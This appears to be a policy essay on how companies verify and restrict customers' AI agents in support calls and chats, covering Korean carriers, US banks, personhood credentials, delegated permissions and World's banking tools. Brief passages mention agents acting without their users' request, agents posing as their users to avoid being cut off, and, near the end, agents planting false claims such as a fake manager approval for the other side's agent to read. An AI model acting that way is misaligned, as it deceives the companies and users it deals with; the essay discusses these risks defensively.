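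Public figures on this abuse are scarce, and the best recent cases involve customers' own AI agents. In *고객님, AI세요?*, the journalist 안 (2026) reports that by late November 2026, South Korea's three mobile carriers and the web company Naver had decided to restrict support calls from AI agents. A service called Pickle makes such calls for users, who type in a question and can follow the call live or read a summary afterwards. The companies complain that AI agents sometimes repeat a question or keep asking unnecessary ones while other customers wait. Ten employees who spend ten minutes on each call can take 60 calls an hour, and five half-hour calls from AI agents would use up a quarter of their time in that hour.

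American banks have similar worries. InternetUA's *Дзвінки в кол-центри і самовільні перекази* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes agents that contacted banks' call centres or did things their users hadn't asked for. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are introducing restrictions. But Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any "uncontrolled" agents get into its platforms, so the restrictions may have come before any harm.

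### Three different demands

A company can ask a customer to prove that she is a person, that she is only one person, or that the account is hers.

Asking a customer to prove she is human, for example by solving a puzzle or waving at a camera, stops an unattended program but not a human thief.

A personhood credential, which proves that a customer is only one person, limits how often somebody can come back under new names. A shop could allow each person two unexplained refunds a year, and an operator with 200 accounts would then need 100 people to make 200 claims in a year. The credential wouldn't stop a thief who wants to empty a single account.

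To prove that the account is hers, the customer usually uses a password, a passkey or a code that the company sends to the phone number on file. This stops the thief unless he has stolen those too, but it doesn't stop the operator, who owns all 200 accounts.

The Atlanta Fed's *Using Digital Identity to Support Access to Payments* (2025) divides the work banks do to check customers into identification, authentication and authorization. Identification establishes who the customer is, from details such as her name, address, date of birth and tax number. Authentication establishes that someone who returns is the same customer, and authorization determines what she may do. A personhood credential can't replace any of these, because it is designed not to reveal who she is.

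The proof a company needs depends on the request:

| Request | A person? | Only one person? | Owner of the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When do you open on Sunday?" | No | No | No |
| "My shoes never arrived. I want my money back." | No | Only to limit repeated claims | Yes, at least of the order |
| "Please change my password." | No | No | Yes, with strong proof |

The shop can tell anyone its opening hours. If bots ask thousands of times, it can slow down the heaviest users or send a stored answer, which costs far less than a new reply from a language model.

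To get the refund, the customer has to show that the order is hers. This check matters less if the shop refunds only the card that paid for the shoes, because a thief's claim would then send the money back to the card's owner. If the claimant wants the refund on a different card, the shop needs much better proof. Proof that she placed the order still doesn't show whether the shoes arrived, and the courier's records are better evidence of that.

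A password reset is the hardest request to verify because the customer may have lost the things that would prove the account is hers. If the shop accepts a date of birth instead, anyone who finds a customer's date of birth can steal her account. It is safer to send a warning to the old email address and phone, then wait two days before resetting the password so that the real owner can object, though a genuine customer also has to wait.

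A personhood credential could help with the password only if the shop recorded the customer's per-site pseudonym when she opened the account. She could then produce the same pseudonym later to show that she holds the same credential. But the pseudonym would be working as a login key. It would prove nothing about an account she opened without it, and someone who had rented the credential could produce it too.

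### What the checks do to customers

Nobody appears to have measured how many people abandon a support chat when it asks for proof of personhood. The nearest evidence is a survey of 1,001 American adults, reported by Tangermann (2026) in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*. More than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before leaving. A 45-second check would use up a quarter of that. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, paid for the survey, and people may not behave as they say they would.

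A customer who is owed $90 may also put up with a check that would drive her away from a shop's front page. If few customers abandon their chats, it may be only because they had no choice, so a low number wouldn't mean that the check was harmless.

An identity check could also make it harder to reach a person. From January 1, 2027, Californians can insist on a human support agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The company must provide one within 15 minutes of the request or schedule a conversation within one business day. A ten-minute identity check would make the 15-minute limit hard to meet. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes the scheduled conversation as a callback, which could also serve as a check. If the company calls the number already on the account, a thief without the customer's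 phone won't get the call.

Many people contact support because their usual proof has failed, for example because they have lost their phone. A check that depends on a phone or a document therefore excludes some of the customers who most need help. Puzzles in a chat window would cause blind customers the same trouble as puzzles at sign-up. A call back is no use to a deaf customer unless the company offers a text version. A man who looks after his elderly father's accounts can prove that he is a person, but not that he is the account holder.

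Some customers have good reasons to ask a question anonymously. A woman planning to leave her husband may want to know how to remove her number from their shared phone plan. If she has to log in first, the company may store her question in an account he can read. A man in debt may want to know what his bank does when a customer misses a payment, without telling the bank that he expects to miss one. A company that needs to limit anonymous questions could accept blind tokens instead of requiring a login.

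Proof of ownership benefits the customer too. Once she has logged in, she doesn't have to type her name, address and order number, and the shop's bot can look up the parcel. It is also harder for someone else to claim her refund. Proof of personhood would save her less time, because the shop can't use it to find her order.

### Giving an agent permission

The simplest way to let an agent deal with a company is to give it the customer's password. According to InternetUA, agents usually get into bank accounts this way, and it may break the bank's rules even if the customer agrees. Because a password doesn't limit what the agent can do, an agent that needs it to check a balance can also transfer the money. The bank can't easily tell the agent's visits from the customer's, and the customer has to change the password to revoke the agent's access.

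Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, solves part of this problem. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. The website checks the signatures against the public key. As *aCAPTCHA* explains, the website then has proof of which agent or operator sent the request, so a scraper can't get in by claiming to be a well-known assistant. But a popular assistant may serve millions of people, and the signature doesn't show which of them made the request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth by linking the agent to a consumer and letting shops control its payments.

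Support needs a similar link between the agent, the customer's account and a set of limits. Authenticated delegation could provide it. For the missing shoes, it might work like this:

1. The customer logs in to the shop herself and chooses what her agent may do.
2. The shop signs a permission that names her account and the agent's public key. It lets the agent claim a refund of up to $90 for one order, payable only to the original card, and it expires on Friday.
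3. The agent contacts support and signs its request, and the shop checks who operates it.
4. The agent presents the permission and proves that it holds the matching secret key. Anyone else who copies the permission can't use it.
5. The shop compares the request with the limits. If the agent asks for a new delivery address, the shop refuses or asks the customer.
6. The shop records what the agent did. The customer can cancel the permission at any time and keep her password.

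In step 1, the customer proves that the account is hers, so no person has to be present for the rest. This makes the arrangement only as safe as the shop's login, because a thief who gets into her account can write a permission for his own agent. The limits also don't stop bad decisions within them. If the permission allows any refund up to $90, an agent can settle for $20 without breaking it.

South Korea's internet security agency gave similar advice on November 24, according to 안. It recommended giving an agent only the permissions it needs and having a person approve anything important.

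The carriers can't use Web Bot Auth for Pickle's calls, because a phone call contains no web request to sign. Their employees recognise an agent when it introduces itself as an AI assistant or admits to being one during the identity check. For some tasks, a human representative can bring a letter of authority and identity documents, but the carriers have no settled way to verify what a customer has allowed an agent to do. They therefore answer some of the agent's general questions and phone the account holder about anything that requires identification. This policy matches the table above fairly well, but the customer still has to answer the phone, which she probably wanted to avoid by using an agent.

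### What World sells to banks

In October 2026, World, the iris-scanning company, announced a package for banks and other financial firms. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) lists three parts: the World ID app, a check for Zoom calls, and AgentKit, which connects agents to verified people. World says the package can protect customers' requests as well as a bank's internal business. It promoted the package with a forecast that AI fraud could cost Americans $40 billion in 2027, though that forecast isn't specific to customer support.

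The Zoom check compares three pictures of a participant: a new selfie, frames from the Zoom video, and the face that World's Orb captured at enrolment, which she keeps in signed form on her phone (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). If all three match, everyone in the call sees a "Human" badge on her picture. World illustrates the danger with the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

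SecurityBrief US reports that the check covers video but not audio, and that World claims a match gives high assurance that the participant is the verified person the others expect. The match connects a face on the screen to an Orb scan, but the badge shows that the face belongs to the bank's finance director only if somebody has also connected that scan to her job. One check keeps the badge active on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. A longer period saves employees time but makes the badge weaker evidence of who is using the account now.

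AgentKit lets a person give an agent proof that she is human without revealing her name. bitbank's *World、AIエージェント向け本人確認ツール「AgentKit」を発表* says the tool can link several agents to one person, so a company could apply a single limit to all of them. This would help a shop whose chat is full of agents from one operator. It wouldn't show a bank whose account an agent may use or what the owner has allowed it to do.

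In *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, defends the system's privacy by saying "Everything is open source and auditable". This does not remove the earlier doubt about whether a particular Orb can be trusted.

The evidence of demand is weak. Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer. Two of the five "design partners" for the Zoom check have a financial interest in World. The investment firm Pantera led a purchase of World's cryptocurrency in July, and Bain Capital's crypto arm joined that purchase and an earlier one. Axios reported in April that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. Employers can get around this by putting an Orb in the office, but a bank can't do the same for all its customers. If a bank's million customers have World's credential at the worldwide rate of about one person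 in 450, around 2,200 of them could use it.

A bank that made the credential compulsory might also face legal trouble. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had offered people cryptocurrency for their consent. The Philippine privacy regulator objected to such rewards later that year. A customer who needs an iris scan to reach her savings is under more pressure to consent than someone offered free tokens.

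### May a company refuse a customer's machine?

A company that uses a bot to answer customers seems to have little right to object when customers use bots to contact it, since both want to save time. For some customers, a bot may be the only practical way to get help. Someone who can't speak on the phone, or who finds long conversations exhausting, could have a bot make the call, and a ban on bots would exclude them along with nuisance callers.

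Companies may also lose business by refusing AI agents. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent*, warns that agents "just stop sending your customers to you." Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, likewise urges businesses to prepare for personal agents as customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company, so he has an interest in the argument. It is still plausible for a shoe shop with dozens of competitors, but much weaker for a Korean mobile carrier, because all three carriers have adopted restrictions and a customer who wants to send an agent can't switch to one that hasn't.

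The company's best argument is that responsibility for a customer's agent is less clear than responsibility for the company's own bot. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, so the airline's customers know who is responsible for the bot. If a customer's agent cancels a phone contract that the customer wanted to keep, the carrier may have to restore the contract and argue about the cost. Korean law has no uniform answer to who is responsible for an agent, according to 안, and the government is considering whether to define and regulate agents by amending its AI law.

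Agents could also make support more expensive. Some customers give up before they reach a person, but an agent can keep waiting and ask for a person every time. In the earlier example of 100,000 chats a month, the company paid $150,000 when 20% of customers reached a person. If agents raised that to 50%, the company would pay $300,000. Part of the increase would come from valid complaints that customers used to abandon, and a company has no good claim to keep saving that money.

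A blanket refusal is also hard to enforce. The carriers detect many agents because the agents disclose that they are AI. If disclosure gets an agent cut off, developers have a reason to make it pose as its user. They can also hire people to make the calls. Сизов (2026), in *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, describes how the start-up Duckbill lets other companies' agents hand difficult tasks to contract workers. Its chief executive includes phone calls among the tasks agents struggle with. A contract worker would pass any test of personhood but would have no more right to the account than the agent that handed over the call.

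The case for refusing an agent therefore depends on the request. A company has little reason to turn away an agent that asks about opening hours, unless it sends an excessive number of requests. If the agent wants a refund or a new password, the company can reasonably refuse until it can check that the account owner has given permission, but it should offer her a quick way to approve the request herself. Banks are considering letting agents view an account but not move money, an arrangement some budgeting programs already use. This is safer than full access, but a list of recent payments may still help a thief answer a bank's security questions.

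The AI AGENT Act, an American bill, would allow platforms to block unregistered agents, according to the vendor OvationCXM. With registration, a shop would know whom to complain to about a badly behaved agent, but it would still need separate proof that a particular customer had sent it.

### When both sides are agents

If the shop and the customer both use software agents, there may be no person typing at either end, so asking whether the other side is human is pointless. The customer's agent needs to verify that it has reached the real shop and check what the shop's agent is authorized to decide. The shop's agent needs to verify that the customer has authorized the other agent to act, and within what limits.

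Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers some of this. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists what it can do. According to *aCAPTCHA*, the secure connection proves which web domain the card came from, but the protocol doesn't verify the listed abilities. The customer's agent could therefore confirm that it was talking to the shop's bot and still find that the bot couldn't grant refunds, even though they were listed on its card.

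Suppose the shop's bot may offer up to $40 for the missing shoes, and the customer has told her agent to accept no less than $60. People would soon realise they were stuck, but the agents might keep rephrasing their positions for hours, with each side paying for every message. A cap of, say, 20 messages would prevent this if both agents then passed the case to people who could change those dollar amounts.

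An agent can also open one chat after another until the shop's bot approves a false claim, much as a bot can keep retrying a sign-up form. The shop can prevent this by tying attempts to the order, so that a new chat continues the old claim.

Each agent also reads text that the other side wrote, and may mistake it for an instruction. A dishonest shop's bot could write "your user has agreed to take a voucher", and a dishonest customer's agent could claim that a manager had already approved the refund. Better models may be fooled less often, but neither side should have to rely on that. The shop's payment system can check the signed permission and the bot's spending limit before it sends any money, whatever the two agents told each other.
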